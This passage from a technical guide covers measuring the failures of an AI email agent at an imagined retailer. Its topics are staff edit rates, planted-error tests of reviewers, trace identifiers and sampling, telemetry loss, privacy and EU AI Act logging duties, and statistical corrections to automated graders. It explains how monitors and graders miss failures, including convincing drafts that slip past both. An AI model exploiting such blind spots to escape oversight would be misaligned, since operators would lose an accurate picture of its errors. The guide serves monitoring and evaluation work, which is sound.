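| Staff make half as many edits of every kind | 13.9% | 3.4% | 800 | 600 |

Halving the number of errors reduces the edit rate by only 1.4 points. Teaching the agent the house style reduces it by more than ten points without preventing any failures. The rate falls most when staff stop checking the agent's output.

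Counting only corrective edits keeps improvements in style from being mistaken for a drop in errors. But the count also falls when users pay less attention, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, since a change in either may mean that physicians have become less vigilant.

The edit rate can also change when different people do the editing. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians into 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and four who changed almost nothing. Some of this variation reflects the job. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*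 reported more editing where they faced closer legal and billing scrutiny, and some used the tool only for the sections they trusted. Suppose two people at the retailer split the drafts evenly, and one edits 70% of their share and the other 10%. Their joint edit rate is 40%. If the first goes on holiday and the second handles every draft, the rate drops to 10%.

A comparison is more trustworthy when the same staff edit the output of both versions. The retailer could randomly assign incoming emails to the old and new versions of the agent during the same week, without telling staff which is which. Rushed work, editing habits and holidays would then affect both versions about equally. The new version could still receive fewer edits without making fewer errors if its errors were more convincing.

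### Planted errors and second reviews

To find out which faults staff miss, the retailer needs to identify the faults in some drafts without relying on staff edits. It can have someone else review a random sample or plant faults itself.

In an independent review, a second person grades the agent's original draft against the customer's email, the policy and the invoice, without seeing what the first person changed. The sample has to include unedited drafts, because they contain 320 of the failures. The drawback is the time this takes. To estimate the share of failures that staff catch, accurate to within about ten percentage points, the retailer needs a sample with around 100 failures. That means reviewing 1,250 drafts, which takes 104 hours.

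Asking users to grade their own drafts takes much less time. In the Davis pilot, physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter an assessment, although most completed fewer than the 20 requested. But someone who overlooked an error while editing will probably overlook it while grading too.

Planting errors gets 100 known failures from 100 drafts. A program takes a draft that a reviewer has approved, changes one detail and puts it in a staff member's queue. When the person presses "send", the software holds the email, records whether they fixed the error and restores the correct version. At two minutes per draft, the test uses a little over three hours of staff time, plus the work of preparing the errors. The results might look like this:

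| Planted error | Drafts | Staff fixed it | Staff edited something else | Staff sent it untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund amount | 40 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Promise that the policy forbids | 30 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Unanswered question | 30 | 3 | 10 | 17 |

Staff fixed 35 of the 100 planted errors, including 60% of the wrong amounts but only 10% of the omissions. An engineer who relied on edits alone would conclude that the agent's main weakness is arithmetic. The 35% rate applies to real failures only if the planted errors have the same mix and are about as hard to spot, so the retailer should model the planted errors on ones its independent reviews have found. It should also keep the tests rare. Planting a hundred errors a week raises the share of faulty drafts from 8% to about 9%, which staff are unlikely to notice.

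Planting errors in drafts deceives the people who review them, so operators should limit its use. Staff should know in advance that some drafts will contain deliberate errors, even if they don't know which. This warning may make them more careful than usual, so a permanent programme will probably give more accurate results than a single week of tests. The software must also prevent planted errors from being released, even after a crash. Where a mistake could injure someone, as in a medical record, a simulation like the one by Biro and colleagues is safer than any test on live work.

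The results should not count towards anyone's pay or discipline. Staff who fear that would start to edit everything, and their edits would no longer indicate errors. The numbers are also too small to judge individuals. If one person catches two planted errors out of five, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

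## Joining the records of one task

The retailer now has traces, service logs, payment records, ratings and edits in different systems. An engineer needs those records side by side to learn that the $60 proposal for a chipped bowl followed a new release of the order service, and that a staff member then changed it to $20. The simplest arrangement is a table with one row per task.

### Task, session, trace and user identifiers

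An engineer can match records from two systems reliably only if they share an identifier. The retailer needs at least four:

- A task ID covers one customer email, from its arrival to its final outcome. The retailer's own software assigns it.
- A session ID covers one conversation with the agent, such as a first draft and the changes that staff ask for in the chat box.
- A trace ID covers one run of the agent. Claude Code normally starts a new trace for each prompt, so a task with two drafts has two traces.
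- A user ID identifies the staff member who handled the email. The customer needs a separate one.

A session ID doesn't reliably identify a single task. If a staff member deals with five emails in one conversation, all five tasks share a session ID. Claude Code's `/clear` command assigns a new session ID, so one task could also have two IDs.

Claude Code also gives identifiers to smaller steps, such as tool calls, and these can be used to recover details missing from the log events. Suppose the retailer connects its order lookup and policy search through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to models. By default, Claude Code's log events then list both tools as `mcp_tool`. According to Anthropic's telemetry reference, a tool call's event and span share a `tool_use_id`, so the retailer can look up the tool's real name on the span.

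The application can attach its own task ID and user ID each time it calls the agent. By default, Claude Code also adds these values as labels on every metric, so 10,000 tasks a week would create at least 10,000 separate series. Keeping task IDs on spans and events but off metrics is cheaper.

### How trace context passes between programs

Trace context is a short piece of text that one program hands to the next so that both record their spans in the same trace. In the format set by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), it looks like this:

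```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The parts are a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the span that made the call, and a flag. The flag here, 01, means the sender may have recorded the trace.

At the retailer, the context would travel like this:

1. An email arrives. The application assigns a task ID and opens a span.
2. The application calls the agent. The Claude Agent SDK copies the context into `TRACEPARENT`, a variable that Claude Code reads as it starts. Claude Code's top span becomes a child of the application's span.
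3. The agent starts the policy subagent. Claude Code nests the subagent's spans under the tool call that started it.
4. If the agent runs a shell command, Claude Code passes `TRACEPARENT` to that command as well. A script that records its own spans can then add them to the same trace.
5. If the agent calls an MCP tool over HTTP, the request can carry the context in a header. The order service can then write the trace ID in its own log.

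In step 4, Claude Code doesn't pass the script the settings that contain the monitoring system's address. The script can assign its spans to the right trace, but the retailer has to configure where it sends them.

Agents that exchange messages can include the trace context in each message. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds it when a message is sent and restores it when the message is received. According to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, the company's agent software also passes W3C trace context along, so the records of a run with several subagents form a single tree.

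The tree shows which program called which, but not where the agent got a particular figure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such tools, found none that explained how evidence, tools, memory and messages together shaped an agent's answer. An engineer still has to compare the $60 in the lookup result with the $60 in the draft.

### One row for the bowl task

| Field | Value | Source |
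|---|---|---|
| Task ID | `task-58213` | Application |
| Trace ID | `4bf92f35…` | Application, passed to the agent |
| Staff member | `staff-17`, a code in place of a name | Application |
| Steps | 10, including one policy search | Agent layer |
| Order service release | Installed the night before | System layer |
| Proposed refund | $60 | Application's saved draft |
| Amount due | $20 | Invoice |
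| Refund in the sent email | $20 | User-feedback layer |
| Ticket reopened within 30 days | Not yet known | Application layer |
| Chance of keeping the trace | 1.0 | Sampling rule |

The application creates the row when the email arrives, and a scheduled program fills in the rest. Every empty field needs a reason, such as "not yet known", "not applicable" or "missing". If the program writes "no" for a ticket that hasn't had time to reopen, the retailer will count an unknown outcome as a good one.

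### Where joins break

The trace context may never reach the next program. By default, Claude Code sends the header that carries it only when connecting directly to Anthropic's service. If the retailer routes requests through its own proxy, it has to turn the header on, and the same setting controls whether shell commands receive `TRACEPARENT`. Interactive sessions ignore incoming context. Recent versions record on each top span whether it joined an existing trace or started its own, so the retailer can count how often the trace was broken.

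An intermediate tool can also damage the data. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, warns that one layer that doesn't follow the shared conventions can break an agent's whole trace. If two layers use different names for the same field, a dashboard may show zeros without any error. Some tools record numbers as text, and a wrapper around software that already emits spans may duplicate them. Groves recommends inspecting the raw spans, because a vendor that claims compatibility may support only part of the conventions.

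Traces of hosted agents can omit part of the run. According to *trace with claude managed agents*, LangChain's wrapper for Anthropic's hosted agents records only top-level session events, not the full activity of subagents. If the retailer used it, the policy search would be missing from the bowl task's trace, and the agent would appear not to have checked the policy. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta of direct trace export for its hosted agents in October 2026. An operator who switches to direct export should run a task with a known subagent and check that all the subagent's spans arrive.

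User identities can be lost similarly. If the retailer's application uses one credential for all its staff, Claude Code's identity fields contain the application's account details, so everyone appears to be the same user. The application should attach the signed-in user's ID to each call. In Claude for Microsoft 365, the spans omit the user's identity if the company accesses the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic suggests comparing the session ID with sign-in or gateway logs to find the user.

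When no identifier remains, an engineer may have to match records by time, which is risky. If the retailer's 10,000 tasks start at random over a 40-hour week, there is about a 50% chance that another task starts within five seconds of any given one. Matching on the order number as well helps a lot. If several records still fit, the engineer should leave the match blank. On machines the operator controls, labels on files and network connections, like those Bao and colleagues use, can reduce the guesswork.

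Clocks on different machines also differ. Suppose that in the retailer's trial with automatic refunds, the agent tells a customer at 10:21:07 that the money has been sent, and the ledger entry has the time 10:21:09. If the ledger's clock is three seconds fast, the entry really appeared at 10:21:06, before the message, but the recorded times make the claim seem to have been false for two seconds.

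The retailer can estimate the difference from any request between the two machines:

Clock difference = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] ÷ 2

The agent's machine sends a request at t₁ and receives the answer at t₄ by its own clock, while the ledger receives the request at t₂ and answers at t₃ by its clock. The ledger's clock is ahead by ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) ÷ 2. If t₁ = 0.0, t₂ = 3.1, t₃ = 3.3 and t₄ = 0.4 seconds, the difference is (3.1 + 2.9) ÷ 2 = 3.0 seconds. The formula assumes that the request and the answer take equally long to travel, so an average over many requests is safer.

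### Outcomes that arrive late

A customer may reopen a ticket weeks after the agent's run has ended. The retailer should store the reopening as a separate record with the task ID, the time the customer wrote, and the time the record reached the table. With both times, the retailer can reconstruct what the dashboard showed on any past date.

Until late outcomes arrive, recent tasks look healthier than they are. To correct for this, the retailer can estimate each week's final total from how quickly tickets usually reopen. With 10,000 tasks in each week, it might see:

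| Age of the tasks | Share of reopenings that usually arrive by then | Reopened so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 100% | 500 (5.0%) | 500 |
| 4 weeks | 80% | 400 (4.0%) | 500 |
| 2 weeks | 60% | 300 (3.0%) | 500 |
| 1 week | 40% | 260 (2.6%) | 650 |

Dividing each count by the share of replies that has usually arrived by then shows that the three older weeks were equally good and the latest was worse, although the agent appears to be steadily improving in the raw percentages. The estimate of 650 has a margin of error of about 80 and depends on customers replying as quickly as before. After a public holiday, for example, late replies would make it too low.

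### Sampling traces

An operator with a lot of traffic may not be able to store every trace. It can decide whether to keep a trace when the trace starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling).

With head sampling, the first program picks, say, 10% of traces at random and passes its decision along in the trace context. This keeps overhead low because the other programs never have to send the unwanted spans. But the program chooses before anyone knows which tasks will go wrong, so a fault that affects five tasks a week would go unrecorded in 59% of weeks (0.9⁵).

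With tail sampling, a collector holds all the spans of each trace until the trace seems complete, then keeps only the interesting traces, such as those with errors or unusually large refunds. This takes more memory, and all the spans of a trace have to reach the same collector. The collector also has to determine when a trace is complete. The bowl task took 55 seconds, including 40 spent waiting for permission, so a collector that waited only 30 seconds would decide whether to keep the trace before the agent had written the draft.

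Keeping the interesting traces distorts every rate that the operator calculates from them. Suppose the retailer keeps all traces with a visible sign of trouble and a random 10% of the others, and reviewers then grade every task whose trace it kept:

| | Tasks | Failures | Traces kept | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sign of trouble | 600 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| No visible sign | 9,400 | 600 | 940 | 60 |
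| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 1,540 | 260 |

The failure rate among the kept traces is 260 ÷ 1,540, or 17%, instead of 8%. Other averages change too. If troubled tasks take 19.4 steps on average and the others 9.4, the average for all tasks is 10, but the average for the kept traces is 13.3.

The retailer can correct this if it stores the probability of keeping each trace:

Estimated failure rate = Σ(yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ πᵢ)

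Here yᵢ is 1 if task i failed and 0 if it didn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the rule keeps its trace. Each trace from the random 10% counts as ten tasks. The estimated failure rate is (200 + 60 × 10) ÷ (600 + 940 × 10) = 800 ÷ 10,000, or 8%. Its margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, because 600 of the 800 failures are estimated from only 60 sampled ones.

If the retailer keeps only the troubled traces, weighting cannot correct the failure rate, because the other 9,400 tasks have zero probability of being kept. The retailer would calculate a failure rate of 33% and miss most of the failures. Each row should record the probability that its task was kept, since the rule for keeping traces will probably change over time.

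The layers also need to keep records of the same tasks. If two layers each independently keep a random 10%, only about 100 of the week's 10,000 tasks will have both records. With four layers, only about one task a week will have all four. Programs can avoid this by following the sampling flag in the trace context or by applying the same sampling rule to the trace ID.

At 10,000 tasks a week, the retailer would produce roughly 200,000 spans, few enough to keep them all. It could sample only the far more numerous system events. Neither head nor tail sampling can account for a ticket that reopens a month later, so an operator that has to sample could keep everything for a few weeks before choosing what to store longer.

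### Lost telemetry

Failed exports also remove traces, but with unknown probabilities, and by default Claude Code keeps running without a warning.

Anthropic documents one way this could happen. From version 2.1.191 until a fix in 2.1.212, Claude Code sent telemetry over HTTP in a form that Azure Monitor and some other services rejected. A company using one of those services could have lost its agents' telemetry after an update while the agents kept working normally. In recent versions, the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR` reports export errors to the application.

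Smaller losses are harder to notice. When Claude Code exits normally, it tries to send any remaining data but soon stops if the monitoring system is slow. Some storage systems drop a span whose text is too long, so raising the limit on captured text to get more detail can lose the whole span.

The basic measure is coverage:

Coverage = tasks with a complete trace ÷ tasks the application gave the agent

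Suppose the retailer has complete traces for 9,700 of its 10,000 tasks, and 710 of those tasks failed. The measured failure rate is 7.3%. If none of the 300 missing tasks failed, the true rate would be 7.1%, and if all 300 failed, it would be 10.1%. The application still has the 300 drafts, so reviewers can grade some of them to narrow the range.

The retailer should calculate coverage by hour, software version and type of task, because coverage could be 97% for the week even if it fell to zero for an hour.

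A test email every few minutes can confirm that all four layers are recording. The retailer should mark these test tasks so that they don't count toward its failure rate. It also needs an alert for missing data, because a chart of errors shows zero both when nothing goes wrong and when no data arrives.

### What text to store

Claude Code has separate settings for storing the content of the agent's work:

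| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Text of prompts and, unless another setting excludes it, responses |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Arguments such as order numbers, file paths and commands |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Tool inputs and results, up to about 60,000 characters each by default |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Each model request and response, with the conversation so far |

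The last setting stores the same text repeatedly. The main agent made four model calls in the bowl task, so the retailer would have at least four copies of the customer's email to protect and eventually delete.

For refunds, the retailer can detect most of the problem from the amount in the order lookup, the proposed refund and the invoice price. It can store these three numbers for every task and keep the full text only for a random sample and for tasks under investigation. It would then detect the bowl error without keeping everyone's emails, although an engineer might lack the text needed to explain some other failure.

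Claude for Microsoft 365 gives a company less choice. Once the company sets up its own collector, the software sends it prompts, document addresses, and tool inputs and outputs by default. The company can limit the length of the text, but it has to do any redaction in the collector.

Redaction should remove names, addresses and card numbers but leave refund amounts, because that is where the errors occur. To test it, the retailer can put invented phone numbers in test emails and count how many reach storage. A program that misses personal details in 1% of emails would still let them through in 100 emails a week.

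The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can store each prompt's hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the text. Identical prompts have identical hashes, so an engineer can find repeats without reading them. But a plain hash doesn't make short text anonymous, because anyone with a list of customers' phone numbers can hash each one and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents anyone without the key from doing this.

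### Access, retention and staff privacy

Joining records makes people easier to identify, even without names. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its users. If only one person works on Sundays, anyone who knows the schedule can identify `staff-17` from a Sunday timestamp. Most engineers need only the row, so the retailer can limit the full text to a few people and log each time they open it.

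The row also shows how quickly each staff member reads, how often they edit and which errors they miss. The retailer should tell staff what it records and why, and report results for groups instead of individuals.

Different records can have different lifetimes. The retailer might keep full text for 30 days, rows for a year and weekly totals indefinitely. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, and it can report each cleanup and how many old files it failed to remove. That cleanup doesn't delete the copies in the operator's monitoring system, which needs its own deletion rule.

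If the text is kept only briefly and a refund is reversed after 60 days, the retailer will still have the row but not the text that might explain the mistake. Keeping a small random sample of the text for longer would preserve some evidence, provided the retailer has a lawful reason to do so.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include certain AI systems used in regulated products (Annex I) and systems for listed purposes such as hiring or border control (Annex III). An agent that drafts refund emails probably isn't high-risk. But Annex III also covers AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the retailer could fall under these rules if it used an AI system to assess staff from their edits.

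The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it. A company that builds an agent for its own use may be both. The main duties are:

- Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the Act's text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.
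- Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must do the same, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the Act does not prescribe a log format or specific fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 12 lists minimum log contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

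None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

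Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The retailer must have a specific purpose and a legal basis for processing personal data, and may process only the data necessary for that purpose. It may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as necessary. Replacing names with codes doesn't exempt the retailer while it can still link the codes to people. If its agent isn't high-risk, the retailer can't use the AI Act's six-month minimum to justify keeping customers' emails.

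Customers and staff can also ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, its deletion. The task ID helps the retailer find every copy. Help Net Security notes that a regulator may want proof that nobody can secretly alter the log, and deletion can conflict with this. A common way to protect the log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. To allow deletion, the retailer can keep the customer's text in a separate store and put only a hash of the text and a random value in the chain. It can then delete the text and the random value without breaking the chain.

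## Estimating the failure rate from several imperfect signals

Once the retailer has joined its records, each task's row contains many signs that suggest failure, such as a grader's flag, a corrective edit or a reopened ticket, but don't establish whether the task failed. To estimate how many of the week's 10,000 tasks failed, the retailer can correct one signal for its known errors, or use several signals to decide which tasks people should review.

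### Correcting a grader's count

Suppose the retailer's automated grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 6% of successes. In a week with 800 failures and 9,200 successes, it flags 640 of the failures and 552 of the successes. That is 1,192 of 10,000 tasks, so the failure rate appears to be 11.9% instead of 8%.

If f is the true failure rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of tasks the grader flags is:

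r = d·f + a·(1 − f)

Solving for f gives the correction:

f = (r − a) ÷ (d − a)

Here, the estimated failure rate is (0.1192 − 0.06) ÷ (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.08. Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and derives a margin of error.

The retailer has to estimate d and a from drafts that people have labelled, and the formula magnifies any mistake by dividing by the gap between them. The table shows what happens if the retailer gets the false-alarm rate wrong by one percentage point when the true failure rate is 8%:

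| Detection rate | True false-alarm rate | Rate the retailer assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 5% | 9.2% |
| 80% | 6% | 7% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 20% | 19% | 16.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 21% | −2.2% |

The weaker grader flags failures only 10 percentage points more often than successes, so a small error can double the estimated failure rate or push it below zero. If a grader flags both equally often, the difference is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

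The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[r(1 − r) ÷ N + f²·d(1 − d) ÷ n₁ + (1 − f)²·a(1 − a) ÷ n₀] ÷ (d − a)²

N is the number of tasks the grader scores, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Running the grader on more tasks shrinks only the term with N. If people label 1,000 random drafts and 80 are failures, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of ±2.3 percentage points. The retailer would get a more precise estimate without the grader, because simply counting the failures in those 1,000 drafts gives a margin of ±1.7 points.

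Correcting a model's grades with human labels often seems to take at least as many labels as direct human review. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The correction would need fewer human labels than direct review in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a similar test with images. Even these results are optimistic, because they assume the operator can label the ideal mix of right and wrong answers.

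Accuracy is again a poor measure of a grader's usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the correction would still need four times as many labels as direct review.

Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven graders beat direct review on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so the correction may become more useful as graders improve.

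### Error rates that don't transfer

The correction stays valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't. The retailer can therefore use last month's labels to correct this month's count. But a new version of the agent may make errors that are harder to spot, which would change the grader's error rates.

Suppose a new version writes more persuasively and fails on 10% of tasks, and the grader now catches only 60% of failures. The grader flags 0.60 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 11.4% of tasks. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.114 − 0.06) ÷ 0.74 = 7.3%. The retailer would conclude that the new version is better than the old one, which failed on 8%.

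In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a real case in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' scores, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points worse with one grader and 22 points worse with another. Both margins of error excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant. The graders were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model and reporting them with the result.

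Separate estimates of the grader's error rates aren't always available for each group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews. The labelled sample contained no pairs in which humans wrote both items, so the researchers had to assume that the grader's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the others.

No correction can help if the grader never flags anything. With r = 0, the formula estimates a failure rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, while human review found 23 defects.

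The agent's grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A program generated the conversations and favoured difficult ones, so the gate might do better with ordinary customers. An operator whose dashboard shows no failures should still check which signals the dashboard uses.

### Reviewing tasks with and without warnings

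A more reliable approach is to have people review random tasks, and to use the signals to decide how many to draw from where. Suppose 1,500 of the retailer's tasks carry at least one warning, such as a grader's flag, a corrective edit, a thumbs-down or an unresolved tool failure. The other 8,500 carry none. Reviewers grade a random sample from each group without seeing the warnings:

| | Tasks | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures |
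|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning | 1,500 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 600 |
| No warning | 8,500 | 170 | 4 | 2.4% | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 320 | 64 | 8% | 800 |

As with the sampled traces, the raw failure rate of 20% (64 of 320) is too high. Scaling each group up to its full size gives a corrected estimate of 800 failures (600 + 200), or 8%.

The variance is the sum of the two groups' contributions, each weighted by the square of its share of all tasks:

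0.15² × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 150 + 0.85² × 0.024 × 0.976 ÷ 170 ≈ 0.000036 + 0.000098 = 0.000134

The square root is 1.16 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% margin of 2.3 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5.7% and 10.3%. The 320 reviews take about 27 hours. A simple random sample would need about 550 reviews, or 46 hours, for the same margin.

Tasks without warnings contribute 73% of the variance (0.000098 of 0.000134), even though reviewers found only four failures there. Each of those failures represents 50 tasks, so a fifth failure would have raised the estimate by half a percentage point. The retailer could reduce the margin of error to 1.8 points by reviewing another 150 tasks without warnings, but only to 2.1 points by reviewing another 150 with warnings. Many teams would probably choose the tasks with warnings, because reading 170 drafts to find four failures seems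 like a waste of time.

The warnings catch an estimated 600 of the 800 failures, or 75%, but this figure is also uncertain. Four failures in 170 drafts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.6% to 5.9%, or 55 to 500 failures among the 8,500 tasks. The warnings could therefore be catching between 55% and 92% of failures.

If the reviewers had found no failures in the 170 drafts, the retailer still couldn't conclude that there were none overall. As a rule of thumb, zero cases in n draws are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, which here is 1.8%, or 150 failures.

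The estimate is right on average even if the warnings are inaccurate, because the reviewers draw at random within each group. Poor warnings only widen the margin of error. Choi and colleagues tested this by sorting models' answers by stated confidence. The models were often badly overconfident, but estimates from the sorted samples were still right on average.

How the labels were divided mattered much more. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when each confidence level got the same number of labels, but 2.5 points when larger groups got more labels.

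### When reviewers make mistakes

The method treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, but reviewers sometimes make mistakes. In the study of the ordering agent, two people independently reviewed the same 80 conversations. They agreed on 90%, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

If the retailer's reviewers miss a fifth of failures and never reject a good draft, an estimate of 800 means about 1,000 tasks failed. A second reviewer can check some of the drafts the first one passed. This helps most for tasks without warnings, where one verdict changes the estimate by 50.

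Reviewers find it harder to agree on what kind of failure occurred than on whether one occurred. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two panels sorted 182 failed agent runs by type. Agreement between the panels was κ = 0.66, while agreement between a language model and people was 0.51. An estimate of the total failure rate is therefore likely to be more reliable than a breakdown by cause.

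Reading traces to learn what goes wrong is also different from estimating how often it happens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with a careful review of about 100 traces, but warns that this sample is too small to give a stable rate for uncommon failures. A random sample of 100 of the retailer's tasks could easily contain four or twelve failures instead of the expected eight.

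### Prediction-powered inference

Even 27 hours of review a week may be too much, so statisticians have developed methods that get more out of each label. Prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate in a random labelled sample and uses the grader to adjust for luck in the draw:

Estimate = labelled failure rate + λ × (flag rate on the unlabelled tasks − flag rate on the labelled tasks)

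Suppose people review 1,000 random drafts and find 85 failures. The grader flags 12.8% of the 1,000 drafts but 11.9% of the others, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad drafts. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 8.5% + 0.5 × (11.9% − 12.8%) = 8.05%.

λ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased. A grader that flags too many tasks does so in both groups, and the excess cancels out. The best λ is lower for a weaker grader. When λ is zero, the estimate is just the failure rate among the labelled tasks.

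For the grader that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 6% of successes, 1,000 labels give these margins:

| Method | Margin | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for grader error | 2.3 points | The grader's error rates are the same for labelled and unlabelled tasks |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.8 points | The labelled tasks are a random sample of all tasks |
| Human labels only | 1.7 points | The labelled tasks are a random sample of all tasks |
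| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5 | 1.4 points | The labelled tasks are a random sample of all tasks |

With a well-chosen λ, the retailer needs about a third fewer labels than with human review alone. Much bigger savings are unlikely. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no method of this kind can save more than half the labels if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

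Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on human choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the human choices as labels, or only 40 to 50 per comparison. With a tuned λ, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. The correction for grader error gave intervals of 76 to 96 points, which are almost useless. The raw grader scores did worst, because in several comparisons their intervals never contained the true value.

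The random sample is the weak point in practice. If engineers label only the drafts that look odd to them, the two groups are no longer comparable and the bias doesn't cancel. Last month's labels are also unreliable if the failure rate has since changed. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label, although some newer versions allow for such influence. With few labels, choosing λ from those same labels also adds uncertainty.

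### Latent-class models and weak supervision

Latent-class models are meant to estimate the failure rate from how the signals agree and disagree, without any labels. They treat each task's true outcome, "failed" or "succeeded", as a hidden category. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the best-known version, which estimates each rater's error rates and the hidden categories together.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the grader and the staff's corrective edits never raise false alarms. The grader catches 640 failures and corrective edits catch 400, including 320 that the grader also catches. The grader therefore catches 80% of the failures that staff catch. If it catches 80% of all failures, the total is 640 ÷ 0.80 = 800.

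Real signals raise false alarms, so the model needs at least three signals. Three yes-or-no signals can produce eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: the failure rate, plus a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each signal. A computer can usually find values for the unknowns that fit the data exactly.

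Weak supervision uses similar models to combine many rough rules, each of which may vote or abstain. This suits the retailer's data, since most tasks have no rating. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which uses the agreement among several language-model graders and a small amount of labelled data to set each grader's weight. Weaver is designed to pick the best of several answers, and a method can do that well but still misjudge how many answers are wrong overall.

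These models usually assume that the signals make their mistakes independently once the truth is known. As *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) writes it, for signals S₁ to Sₖ and truth Y:

P(S₁, …, Sₖ | Y) = P(S₁ | Y) × … × P(Sₖ | Y)

For the retailer, this means that staff are as likely to notice a failure the grader missed as one it caught. That is unlikely, because both can miss failures in a fluent, confident draft. Suppose staff still fix 400 failures, but the grader also caught 370 of them. The estimate becomes 640 × 400 ÷ 370 = 692, a drop of more than 100 failures. The grader and the staff agree more often, which makes both look more accurate than they are.

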